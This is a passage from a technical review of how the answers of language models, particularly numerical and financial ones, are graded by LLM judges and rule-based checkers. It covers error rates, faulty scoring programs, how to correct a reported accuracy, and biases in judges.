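where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. With nine items, every possible value is a multiple of 1/60. All eight published correlations for tool use are such multiples (0.7833, for example, is 47/60), which would be a strange coincidence if the researchers had ranked hundreds of answers. With only nine items, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.3.

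The weak result for describing data also casts doubt on the benchmark's rankings for that task. GPT-4o gave five models scores between 98.1 and 98.8 out of 100, but its rankings match those of experts too loosely to establish which of the five is best.

### How a high correlation can hide missed errors

The correlations in *FinLFQA* are Pearson correlations. If *x* is the expert's score for an answer and *y* is the judge's, and a bar marks an average, the formula is

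*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

The correlation formula subtracts each grader's own average, so a judge that always scores one point too high still has a perfect correlation of 1 with the expert. For example, an expert might give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points while the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 4, the expert passes one answer and the judge passes two.

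A false acceptance also lowers the correlation about as much as a false rejection does. Suppose experts give 5 points to 30 correct answers and 1 point to 20 answers with a wrong figure. The table compares two imaginary judges that also give only 5s and 1s.

| Judge | Wrong answers given 5 points | Correct answers given 1 point | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 0.80 |
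| Strict | 0 of 20 | 5 of 30 | 0.82 |

Both correlations are close to the 0.81 that *FinLFQA* found for numerical correctness, even though the lenient judge accepts a quarter of the wrong figures and the strict judge accepts none. To tell the two judges apart, researchers would have to publish how many wrong answers received a high score.

The judge in *FinLFQA* may have been lenient. It gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 13.7 points out of 15, or about 4.6 out of 5 on each scale. The separate check that extracts and compares numbers found that those answers contained only 58% of the gold answers' figures, and that only 38% of the figures they gave were in the gold answers. Some mismatches will be harmless, because a good answer can leave out an intermediate result or include a true figure that the gold answer lacks. Still, marks this high are surprising for answers that lack about two fifths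 of the expected numbers. GPT-4o was also grading its own work, which may have made it more generous.

Average agreement has a similar weakness. *Fin-RATE* reports agreement of about 90%, which leaves some 145 disagreements in each set of 1,500 answers. These could be harmless differences between "partial" and "correct", or they could all be cases where the judge accepted an otherwise good answer with a wrong figure. *Fin-RATE* does not report agreement separately for numerical errors, so its results fit either possibility.

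### When rules can check the answer

Many numerical questions have a single right answer, so a program can check the responses, and researchers can count exactly how often a grader accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where developers use automatic graders to train models by rewarding correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai, Wang and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

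How far the two kinds of mistake offset each other in an overall score depends on the system's true accuracy, *a*. If the judge accepts a share *f* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of the correct ones, the measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*)*a*

With the judge's rates on MATH-500, a system with true accuracy *a* would score 0.336 + 0.502*a*. A system that is right 70% of the time would score 68.7%, so the judge would seem almost perfect. But a system that is right 50% of the time would score 58.7%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score only 78.8%. The judge overstates the weaker system's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to about 20.

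Other judges have done far better. The table compares the MATH-500 result with those of GPT-4o-mini on the Google questions and of two judges from the solar-cell study in the previous section.

| Judge | Answers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Solar-cell data | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | General knowledge | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | Solar-cell data | 10.3% | 16.6% |
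| Judge on MATH-500 | Mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% |

The strength of the judge explains part of the range. On the same solar-cell answers, Qwen3-14B accepted about a hundred times as many wrong ones as Claude Opus. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*. They used the small Gemma-2-27b to judge most of their answers because it was cheap, but switched to Gemini 1.5 Pro for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it was noticeably better at grading numbers.

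The type of answer probably matters too. An answer in MATH-500 may be a fraction, an interval or an algebraic expression, so a judge may have to do some math to decide whether two answers are equal. To check LinkedIn's revenue, it only has to find the figure, convert the unit and compare the digits.

The best explanation for the 33.6% is a weaker judge combined with harder comparisons, so the figure is a poor guide to how a leading model would grade a revenue figure. A missing gold answer can also cause many false acceptances, as the tests with planted errors showed, but that is unlikely to be the reason here because Gupta and Joshi define judges of this kind as comparing an answer with a reference.

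#### The errors of rule-based checkers

Rule-based checkers mostly make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99, where "positive" now means a correct answer. Average recall is between 0.86 and 0.93, so the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so they reject 42% to 65%.

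When rule-based checkers reject correct answers, the usual cause is a difference in form, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these wrong rejections involved language, formatting or notation. Only 2.5% of the answers rejected by the language-model judge in *FinRetrieval* were correct, though the questions were simpler.

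Settings that seem minor can greatly change which correct answers a rule-based checker accepts. Xin (2026; also reported by Gupta and Joshi) rewrote gold answers in mathematically identical forms and tested them on four configurations of common checkers. The most tolerant configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed about half of the rewrites. Developers who rely on a rule-based checker should therefore test it on correct answers in several formats, as they would a language-model judge.

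Rules that are too permissive can also accept wrong answers. One of the checkers that Xin tested accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the gold value is 10,000 or more, probably because it uses a relative tolerance of 0.01%. An error of one is harmless for Microsoft's total revenue of about $110,000 million, but not for an exact count.

The number check in *FinLFQA* may have a more serious fault. It compares figures after multiplying them by factors such as 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000, so that 0.08 matches 8% and 3 million matches 3,000 thousand. If it accepts any of these matches regardless of the stated unit, it would also accept $5,259 billion as LinkedIn's revenue, which is a thousand times too high.

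In *BizFinBench*, Lu and colleagues estimate that exact matching adds an error of about 2% to their results. Their program also sometimes fails to find the final answer, so they treat the reported accuracy as an approximate lower bound.

#### Combining rules with a judge

Developers often combine the two kinds of grader because they tend to err in opposite directions. The table shows the expected results of combining them, using the error rates from MATH-500 and assuming that the rules and the judge make mistakes independently.

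| Accept the answer if | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The rules accept it | 0% | 10.4% |
| The judge accepts it | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Either accepts it | 33.6% | 1.7% |
| Both accept it | 0% | 24.9% |

Developers commonly run the rules first and send the judge only the answers they reject, so an answer is accepted if either grader accepts it. This recovers most of the correct answers that the rules reject, but it doesn't reduce the judge's false acceptances, because the rules reject the wrong answers and send them all to the judge. TinyV, a small model that Xu and colleagues trained for this purpose, adds only 6% to the time of each training step. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false acceptance rate, the number a developer would most need to know, is unreported.

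Accepting an answer when either the rules or the model accepts it would make sense with a judge as accurate as Claude Opus in the solar-cell study, since it would let through about 0.1% of the wrong answers. With a weak judge, it would be safer to have a person check the answers that the rules reject. This takes less work than checking every answer, since those the rules accept are almost always right.

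### When the gold answer is wrong

When the gold answer is wrong, a language model judge and a rule-based checker will make the same mistake, so their agreement will look like evidence that they are right. Human graders who rely on the gold answer will make that mistake too.

If 5% of the gold answers are wrong, a system that is always right can score only 95%, while one that repeats the mistakes in the gold answers can score 100%. These errors matter a great deal when the best systems score above 90% and are two points apart, though they matter little when systems score around 60%.

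Published error rates vary widely. In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined answers that a checker had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct, because the gold answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. In a sample of questions that require a database query, 62% had annotation errors. Neither rate comes from finance. A common difficulty there is that a company can restate an earlier year's revenue, so a gold answer from the original report will differ from a correct answer based on the later one.

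The three finance benchmarks produced their gold answers in different ways. For *FinLFQA*, annotators wrote the answers and people with financial expertise checked them. The team also turned each verified calculation into a short Python function that anyone can rerun. This protects well against arithmetic mistakes, but it doesn't help if the annotator took a figure from the wrong column, because the function will reproduce the wrong result.

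For *BizFinBench*, GPT-4o drafted the answers, and three financial experts, each with more than five years' experience, had to agree on every answer. This is a demanding standard, but people who start from a plausible draft may overlook a mistake they would not have made themselves.

*Fin-RATE* relied more on models. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions and gold answers, and then both it and Qwen3-235B checked them. *Fin-RATE* discarded any question if either model found fault with the answer. People reviewed the rest against the filings and recalculated every number.

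Two of the three judges in *Fin-RATE* helped produce the gold answers they later graded against. If both models misread the same kind of table, the mistake would pass the automatic checks, and only the human review could catch it. The filtering may also have removed good questions that one of the models misunderstood. The remaining questions could then be easier to grade than real users' questions, which would raise the judges' agreement with people.

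DeepSeek-V3.2 also showed no sign of an advantage from having written the test. On questions about a single document, the panel marked 20% of its answers as fully correct, compared with 40% for Qwen3-235B and 39% for GPT-4.1.

Human experts answered the same questions. On comparisons between companies, 83% of their answers were graded correct, 15% partial and 2.5% (63 answers) incorrect. Some of those 63 are probably the experts' own mistakes, but others could be faults in the gold answers or the grading. Checking them against the filings would take little work and would show which are which. Developers can check their own tests the same way, starting with the questions on which several good systems give the same figure but the gold answer differs.

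## Rescoring the same answers under different rules

Rescoring saved answers can expose faults in a grading program. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) rescored three models' answers to 96 tax questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests. The original scoring program deleted decimal points before it read the amount, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. The gold answer was $259,487, and the program allowed a difference of about 10%, but the misread amount was about a hundred times too high. Correcting the program raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each model.

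The same program could never accept an answer when the gold value was zero. It accepted a whole number *c* if

|*c* / (*g* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

where *g* is the gold value. The added 0.1 presumably prevents division by zero. But if *g* is 0, *c* has to lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and no whole number does. Four of the 96 questions had a gold value of zero, so every model got them wrong whatever it answered.

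These are clear faults, but results can also change a great deal between two reasonable grading rules.

### Twelve models under three rules

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduced IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Of these, 92 require calculating something, such as the largest dividend a bank may pay. The rest ask what a rule requires, when it applied or whether two passages contradict each other. Twelve models answered every question, and Pall scored the same answers in three ways.

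The first method, "strict" scoring, uses a program that accepts an answer if its text matches the gold answer apart from capitals and punctuation, if its wording is similar enough, or if it contains exactly the same set of numbers. For the 62 questions about contradictions, the program instead compares the yes or no. The second method uses phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, as a judge, with instructions to ignore differences in format and allow rounding within 1%. The judge graded every answer except those about contradictions, which kept the program's result. The third method accepts an answer if either the program or the judge does.

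| Model | Strict | Judge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (9th) | 96.6% (5th) |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5% (2nd) | 92.4% (7th) | 97.3% (4th) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.7% (10th) | 98.0% (1st) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.3% (4th) | 94.3% (2nd) | 97.5% (3rd) |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% (5th) | 93.4% (5th) | 97.8% (2nd) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% (6th) | 87.2% (11th) | 94.1% (8th) |
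| LLaMA-3-8B | 78.1% (7th) | 93.6% (4th) | 96.3% (6th) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.1% (8th) | 93.8% (3rd) | 97.5% (3rd) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.9% (9th) | 93.1% (6th) | 97.5% (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) | 96.6% (5th) |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9% (11th) | 91.4% (8th) | 95.6% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (7th) | 98.0% (1st) |

Models with the same score share a rank, and the next model gets the next number. Accuracy ranges from 75% to 90% under strict scoring, from 87% to 95% under the judge, and from 94% to 98% when an answer counts as correct if either method accepts it. Only Kimi K2 has the same rank under strict scoring and the judge.

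The rank correlation between strict scoring and the judge is −0.27, which is not statistically significant. With only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4. The two rankings are therefore unlikely to agree closely, but they could still have a weak positive relationship.

The ranks also exaggerate some of the changes. Under strict scoring, the bottom seven models are within four points of one another. Under the judge's scoring, only eight answers separate second place from seventh. On 148 of the 406 questions, all twelve models got the same strict verdict, so the strict ranking depends on the other 258.

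Gemini 2.5 Pro's change is too large to dismiss in this way, since it gained 76 correct answers and went from tenth to first. Its strict score was lowest on the calculation questions, at 49%. Those questions came with a prompt to show the working, which conflicted with a general instruction to give only the answer. An answer with working usually contains more numbers than the gold answer, so it fails the test for identical numbers even when the result is right.

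Strict scoring may also be less strict than its name suggests. The wording test requires a similarity of only 0.72, and it compares spelling as well as whole words. "Rs. 91,000 crore" would score about 0.93 against "Rs. 19,000 crore", so the program as described could accept an answer with two digits swapped. Pall gives "19,000 crore" for "Rs. 19,000 crore" as an example of a correct answer that string matching would reject, but this program should accept it because the numbers are identical.

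The judge, phi4-mini, was not reliable enough to settle which ranking is better. In an earlier trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged most of the answers that strict scoring rejected. Pall reviewed 174 answers on which the two models disagreed and sided with phi4-mini on 43% of them, and on only 35% (24 of 68) of those involving calculations. These were the disputed cases, so phi4-mini's overall accuracy is higher. In a separate sample of 64 answers on which the available methods gave the same verdict, Pall agreed with 89% of the verdicts.

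### Why accepting either verdict can only raise scores

DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked last under strict scoring but tied for first when an answer counted as correct if either strict scoring or the judge accepted it. Strict scoring accepted 305 of its answers. The judge reviewed 99 of the answers that strict scoring had rejected and accepted 93, which brought the total to 398, or 98.0%.

But the judge also rejected 23 answers that strict scoring had accepted. If those count as wrong, the total falls to 375, or 92.4%, and the model is joint seventh. Suppose strict scoring accepts a share *s* of the answers, and the judge accepts a share *u* of those it rejected and rejects a share *d* of those it accepted. The two scores are then

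judge alone: *s* − *ds* + (1 − *s*)*u*

either verdict: *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*

The second formula leaves out *ds*, the answers the judge would take away, so it cannot lower a score, even if the judge is poor. A judge that approved everything would give every model 100%.

Models that fail the strict test most often can gain the most from the judge, because it has more of their rejected answers to review. Gemini 2.5 Flash had only 35 rejected answers, and the judge accepted 28 of them. If the judge accepted 90% of every model's rejected answers, a gap of 14.5 points would shrink to about 1.5. The actual range shrank to 3.9 points because the judge accepted a larger share of rejected answers from some models than from others.

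The judge probably should not have rescued some of these answers. Pall's review of disputed verdicts included ten of the 93 DeepSeek answers that the judge had rescued, and Pall considered seven of the ten wrong. Counting those seven as wrong would lower DeepSeek's score from 98.0% to 96.3% and its rank from joint first to joint sixth. However, this comparison is unfair to DeepSeek because the other models would keep all their doubtful rescues.

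DeepSeek's last place under strict scoring was also a poor guide to its ability. When Pall had eleven of the models answer the questions again under a shared length limit, DeepSeek's strict score rose by 10.6 points to 85.7%, the second highest. No other model's score changed by more than 4.2 points. Some of DeepSeek's new answers were shorter, such as "fifteen crore rupees", which replaced a full sentence. The cause of the rise is unclear because the service that ran the model may also have changed in the meantime.

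The same kind of rule distorted a public leaderboard for *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Taiwan. Models had to put the final answer in a box. If a model didn't, the grading program searched the text for a letter that could be the answer. One model that used the box on 6% of the exam questions ranked two places above a model that used it on 95%. The search was meant to be fair to models that didn't follow the format, but as a result only the models that did follow it were graded strictly.

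Even a well-documented and well-meant change to a grading program can alter a ranking when it only adds passes. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) used a newer version of the official grading program to regrade stored runs by AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than answer questions. No pass became a fail, but one model rose from ninth to joint fifth, and 4 of the 136 pairs of submissions changed order.

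It would be fairer to let the judge challenge the program's passes as well as its failures, and to have a person settle disagreements. If that is too much work, checking a random sample of passes and failures would at least show whether the failures the judge overturns outnumber the passes that should have failed.

### What a change of tolerance does

Pall also ran the judge with two smaller tolerances, one allowing no rounding and the other allowing rounding within 0.1%. The table shows four of the twelve models.

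| Model | Exact | Within 0.1% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 95.6% (2nd) | 94.6% (4th) | 92.4% (7th) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 94.3% (3rd) | 93.6% (5th) | 88.7% (10th) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.8% (1st) | 95.8% (1st) | 93.1% (6th) |
| Mistral-7B | 89.4% (6th) | 88.9% (9th) | 91.4% (8th) |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill fell from 2nd to 4th to 7th as the tolerance grew. These ranks exaggerate the drop because it was tied for 2nd with four other models. Seven of the twelve models moved by at least four places.

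Eleven of the twelve models scored lower at 1% tolerance than under exact matching, and LLaMA-3.3-70B had 23 fewer answers marked correct. A wider tolerance should never lower a score, because an answer that matches exactly is also within 1%. The judge evidently didn't apply the tolerance as a rule. A mention of rounding may have made it look harder for differences between numbers, though Pall's results can't confirm this. The test is therefore better evidence of how a small judge reacts to a changed prompt than of how tolerance affects scores.

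*ChartAgent* (2025), a study of questions about charts, scored answers by calculating the relative error directly, using tolerances from 0.1% to 15%. As expected, accuracy rose as the tolerance widened, and the same system ranked first at every tolerance.

A consistent rule can still affect systems unequally. *WirelessBench* (2026), a test about wireless networks, cut its tolerance to 0.1%. GPT-4o's score fell from 68.0% to 51.8%, while the score of a system that checked its answers with software tools fell only from 84.6% to 79.1%. The gap between them grew from about 17 points to 27 because many of GPT-4o's answers were close but not exact. Which gap matters depends on the use. An error of half a percent might not matter to an engineer making a rough estimate, but it would matter to an accountant reconciling two ledgers.

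#### The off-by-one fault

A relative tolerance that looks tiny can also be too loose for large numbers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four rule-based checkers on answers that differed from the gold value by exactly one. Three rejected every such answer. The fourth rejected them all when the gold value was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more.

The cause is the faulty checker's relative tolerance of one in ten thousand, or 0.01%. An answer that is off by one passes if

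1 ≤ 0.0001 × *g*

which is true whenever *g* is at least 10,000. For a gold value of 9,000, the allowed difference is 0.9, so 9,001 fails. For 20,000 it is 2, so 20,001 passes. More generally, an error of any fixed size passes once the gold value reaches that error divided by the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1%, an answer that is off by one passes from 100 upwards.

Overall, the checker accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers. That rate is a poor guide to its performance on other question sets, because it depends on how many of the gold values were large. The rate would be 0% for questions about small counts and 100% for questions about amounts above 10,000.

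A tolerance can accept wrong answers when numbers have to be exact, such as identifiers and dates. If a program stored 31 December 2024 as 20241231 and treated it as an ordinary number, a tolerance of 0.01% would allow a difference of 2,024, so every date in 2024 would pass. Developers can prevent this by marking which gold answers need an exact match and applying the tolerance only to the rest.

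### Correcting a reported accuracy

Rescoring reveals that graders disagree, but not how far a score is from the truth. If people have graded a sample of the answers, developers can estimate the judge's error rates and use them to correct the score for the whole test. Let *p* be the system's true accuracy, *a* the judge's false acceptance rate and *r* its false rejection rate. By the formula in the previous section, the observed accuracy *q* is

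*q* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*

Solving for the true accuracy gives

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. It works only if *a* + *r* is less than 1, meaning the judge must be better than chance.

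Suppose a judge accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones. If it reports an accuracy of 80%, the true accuracy is (0.80 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.02), or about 78%. The reported accuracy is less than two points too high because most of the answers were correct, which left few wrong ones for the judge to accept.

This judge would overstate the accuracy of any system whose true accuracy is below *a* / (*a* + *r*), which is 88%, and understate it for any system above that. A system that got everything wrong would still score 15%. The measured gap between two systems would be the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *r*, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.3.

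The corrected figure has its own uncertainty, because *a* and *r* are only estimates. If the test has *n* answers, and people graded a separate sample of *m*<sub>0</sub> wrong and *m*<sub>1</sub> correct ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (1 − *a* − *r*)²

With 1,000 test answers and 100 human-graded answers of each kind, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from about 74% to 84%. That range is much wider than the two-point correction, so the interval is more informative than the correction for a judge this good. The correction matters more for a worse judge, but the interval also widens because the last term divides by a smaller number.

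#### The same judge as an error detector

The same error rates look different when the purpose is to find individual mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge in the example would produce these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (100) | 85 | 15 |
| Correct answers (900) | 18 | 882 |

The judge flags 103 of the 1,000 answers, so its estimate of the error rate is 10.3%, close to the true 10%. But it misses 15 wrong answers, and 18 of its flags are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the judge would catch eight or nine of them and flag about 20 correct ones, so around 70% of its flags would be false alarms.

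The correction also works for error rates. Subtracting *r* from the share of answers flagged and dividing by 1 − *a* − *r* gives (0.103 − 0.02) / 0.83, or 10%. But it can't help when the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives an error rate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI systems that handle transactions, in which the judge found no faults but human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction based only on the judge's verdicts can recover such errors, so developers also need people to check some of the answers it accepted.

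### When the judge treats models differently

Correcting every model's score with error rates measured once assumes that *a* and *r* are the same for all models. In other words, it assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on how the model writes.

IndiaFinBench gives reason to doubt this. The judge accepted 80% to 94% of the answers that strict scoring had rejected, depending on which model wrote them, and rejected 2.8% to 13.5% of those that strict scoring had accepted. Strict scoring also makes mistakes, so these are not true error rates. An even-handed judge could still produce some of the variation, for instance if one model's strict failures were mostly formatting problems and another's were real errors. But the judge rejected about 38 of LLaMA-3.3-70B's 281 strict passes and only 7 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 251, a difference too large to be chance.

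Suppose the judge really rejected 2.8% of one model's correct answers and 13.5% of another's, both models were right 90% of the time, and the judge accepted 15% of the wrong answers from each. The first model would score 89.0% and the second 79.4%. Correcting both scores with an average false rejection rate of about 8% would widen this false gap from 9.6 points to 12.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates made Gemma appear 33 points worse, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

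The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where the factor 1 − *a* − *r* was 0.09. For Qwen, the factor was 0.38. Dividing by numbers this small magnifies any mistake in the rates. With a factor of 0.83, as in the example above, the same mistake would distort the result much less. A good judge therefore reduces the effect of unequal error rates as well as of errors in general.

Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model and reporting them with their uncertainty. In the biology test, separate rates removed the confident wrong result, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Another method worked better there. It starts with an estimate from the human grades for each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine it. This correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5.

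A judge's false acceptance rate is hard to measure separately for a good model because the model makes few mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time gives only about 40 wrong answers to the 406 questions in IndiaFinBench. If the judge accepted six of those 40, its false acceptance rate for that model could be from about 7% to 29%, even after people had graded every answer. Developers could enlarge the sample by adding planted errors, provided the errors resemble the mistakes the model really makes.

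## Tests for bias in judges

A judge is biased if its verdicts depend on something other than whether the answer is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recounts three such biases that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. Judges of chat assistants favoured answers because of their position, because of their length, or because the judge had written them. Much of the research on these biases uses judges that compare two answers or score one without a gold answer, so the results don't carry over directly to checking a figure against a known value.

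### Order of presentation

The test for order bias is to show the judge two answers, swap them and ask again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) ran this test on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instructions better. Swapping changed 32% of the verdicts by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% of those by the stronger MiniMax models.

The study recommends randomising the order. This stops the bias from favouring one system, but it doesn't correct any verdicts. When a swap changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that changes 14.7% of its verdicts is wrong at least 7% of the time, averaged over both orders. Asking in both orders and treating a changed verdict as undecided takes twice as many calls to the judge. It identifies these cases, but not mistakes that stay the same in both orders. In the planted-error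 test by Doddapaneni and colleagues, a swap would have exposed more than half, but not all, of the judge's failures.

Order matters much less when there is a gold answer, because the judge normally grades one candidate at a time. It can still have a small effect when a question has several acceptable gold answers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested this by listing the gold answers in three different orders. The larger judges' verdicts stayed consistent, while most of the smaller judges were more sensitive to the order.

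### Long and fluent answers

Testing for length bias is harder, because a longer answer usually contains more information. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model add a few explanatory phrases to an answer without changing its facts, and human raters confirmed that the rewrites preserved its quality. *When the Judge Changes* added the same harmless padding to every answer. Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax, so this bias too is smaller in better judges but doesn't disappear.

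Fluent reasoning can mislead a judge even when it has the gold answer to check against. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the gold answer and a candidate answer with its working, and either gave a one-word verdict on the final answer or reasoned at length first. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B graded 96.0% of the answers correctly with one word but only 85.5% after reasoning. Its extra errors were mostly on answers with partly correct working and a wrong result, where it followed the plausible steps and overlooked the final number.

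A possible remedy is to make the judge extract the final figure before giving a verdict. The one-word prompt comes close to testing this, because it tells the judge to look only at the final answer. In mathematics, it did better than long reasoning for 8 of the 13 judges tested with both. But the prompt also shortened the reply, so the improvement may not come from the focus on the final answer.

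Extraction would also let a program work out the verdict, which should prevent verdicts that contradict the judge's own reasoning. In *RUMBA*, a test of how well chatbots remember long conversations, Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026) had a linguist examine 77 errors by POLLUX, a model trained to grade Russian text. In 21, the reasoning was mostly plausible but the verdict contradicted it. In 50, POLLUX misjudged whether the candidate answer kept the gold answer's key meaning. Extraction can't help with those if the judge picks out the wrong part of the answer.

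### The judge's own model family

A test for whether a judge favors its own model family should compare its error rates on that family's answers and on other models' answers, using human grades or fixed rules to identify errors. Higher scores alone don't show bias, because the family's answers may be better.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) offers indirect evidence on whether judges favour their own model family. Three judges of similar size graded a small Qwen model's mathematics answers without seeing the gold answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the correct answers. The Qwen judge then accepted 16% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for a Llama judge and 27% for an OLMo judge, so it was not especially poor at detecting its own family's mistakes. It might still score all Qwen answers too high, because setting a separate threshold for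 each judge would have hidden that bias.

A judge has less room for favouritism when it has a gold answer, because it has to match a particular figure. In *Fin-RATE*, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored poorly on a test it had helped to write and grade, which is consistent with this.

Developers often use a judge from a different model family than the models being tested. Shevtsova and colleagues avoided GPT judges because GPT models were among those they tested. This should prevent a judge from favouring its own style, but it protects less well against mistakes the models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

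### Prompt wording

The wording of a judge's prompt matters even when the judge has a gold answer, as the different tolerances in the IndiaFinBench study showed. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts, ranging from a bare 45-token request to 301 tokens of detailed guidelines with examples. The three best judges improved slightly with more detail. The others agreed less with people as the instructions grew longer, perhaps because they couldn't follow so many at once.

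Laddha and colleagues instead told the judges to adopt a role, such as a strict or lenient grader. The lenient role included giving partial credit and not penalising minor errors. The table shows the share of answers the judges graded correctly.

| Judge | Reply | No role | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One word | 86.8% | 76.6% | 86.7% |
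| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | With reasoning | 87.6% | 86.5% | 75.7% |

Qwen3-14B's grading hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B began to accept wrong answers that came with reasonable working. Phi-4-mini began to reject correct answers when it reasoned at length. Developers who use a small judge should therefore regrade a sample of answers whenever they change the prompt, even if the change seems unrelated to correctness.

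### Leniency

For wrong numbers, the most important bias is leniency, the tendency to accept doubtful answers. Thakur and colleagues tested eleven language models and two string-matching programs as judges of short answers to 400 trivia questions. They chose trivia because people rarely disagree about the answers, and individual human graders matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Nearly all the judges recognised correct answers about equally well. The weaker judges did worse mainly because they accepted more wrong answers.

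The team also sorted the wrong answers of one small model by type. The example question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey: Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. The last two columns show how often two of the best judges rejected each type.

| Error | Example | Share of wrong answers | GPT-4 Turbo rejects | Llama 3 70B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | James I in place of Henry VIII | 86.9% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
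| Under-specified | "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without numbers | 37.3% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Too few names | Only four names | 2.5% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Too many names | James I added to the list | 2.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Other | "I do not know" | 1.2% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have had more than one fault. The last three rows probably cover about ten answers each or fewer, but the contrast between the first two is clear. Both judges caught almost every wrong name but accepted most answers that were too vague.

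In a financial answer, "5,259" for "$5,259 million" is under-specified, like "Edward" for "Edward VI". A judge may accept it because nothing in it contradicts the gold answer. Judges may therefore miss omitted units and reporting periods more often than wrong digits, which would fit GPT-4-Turbo's trouble with planted unit errors.

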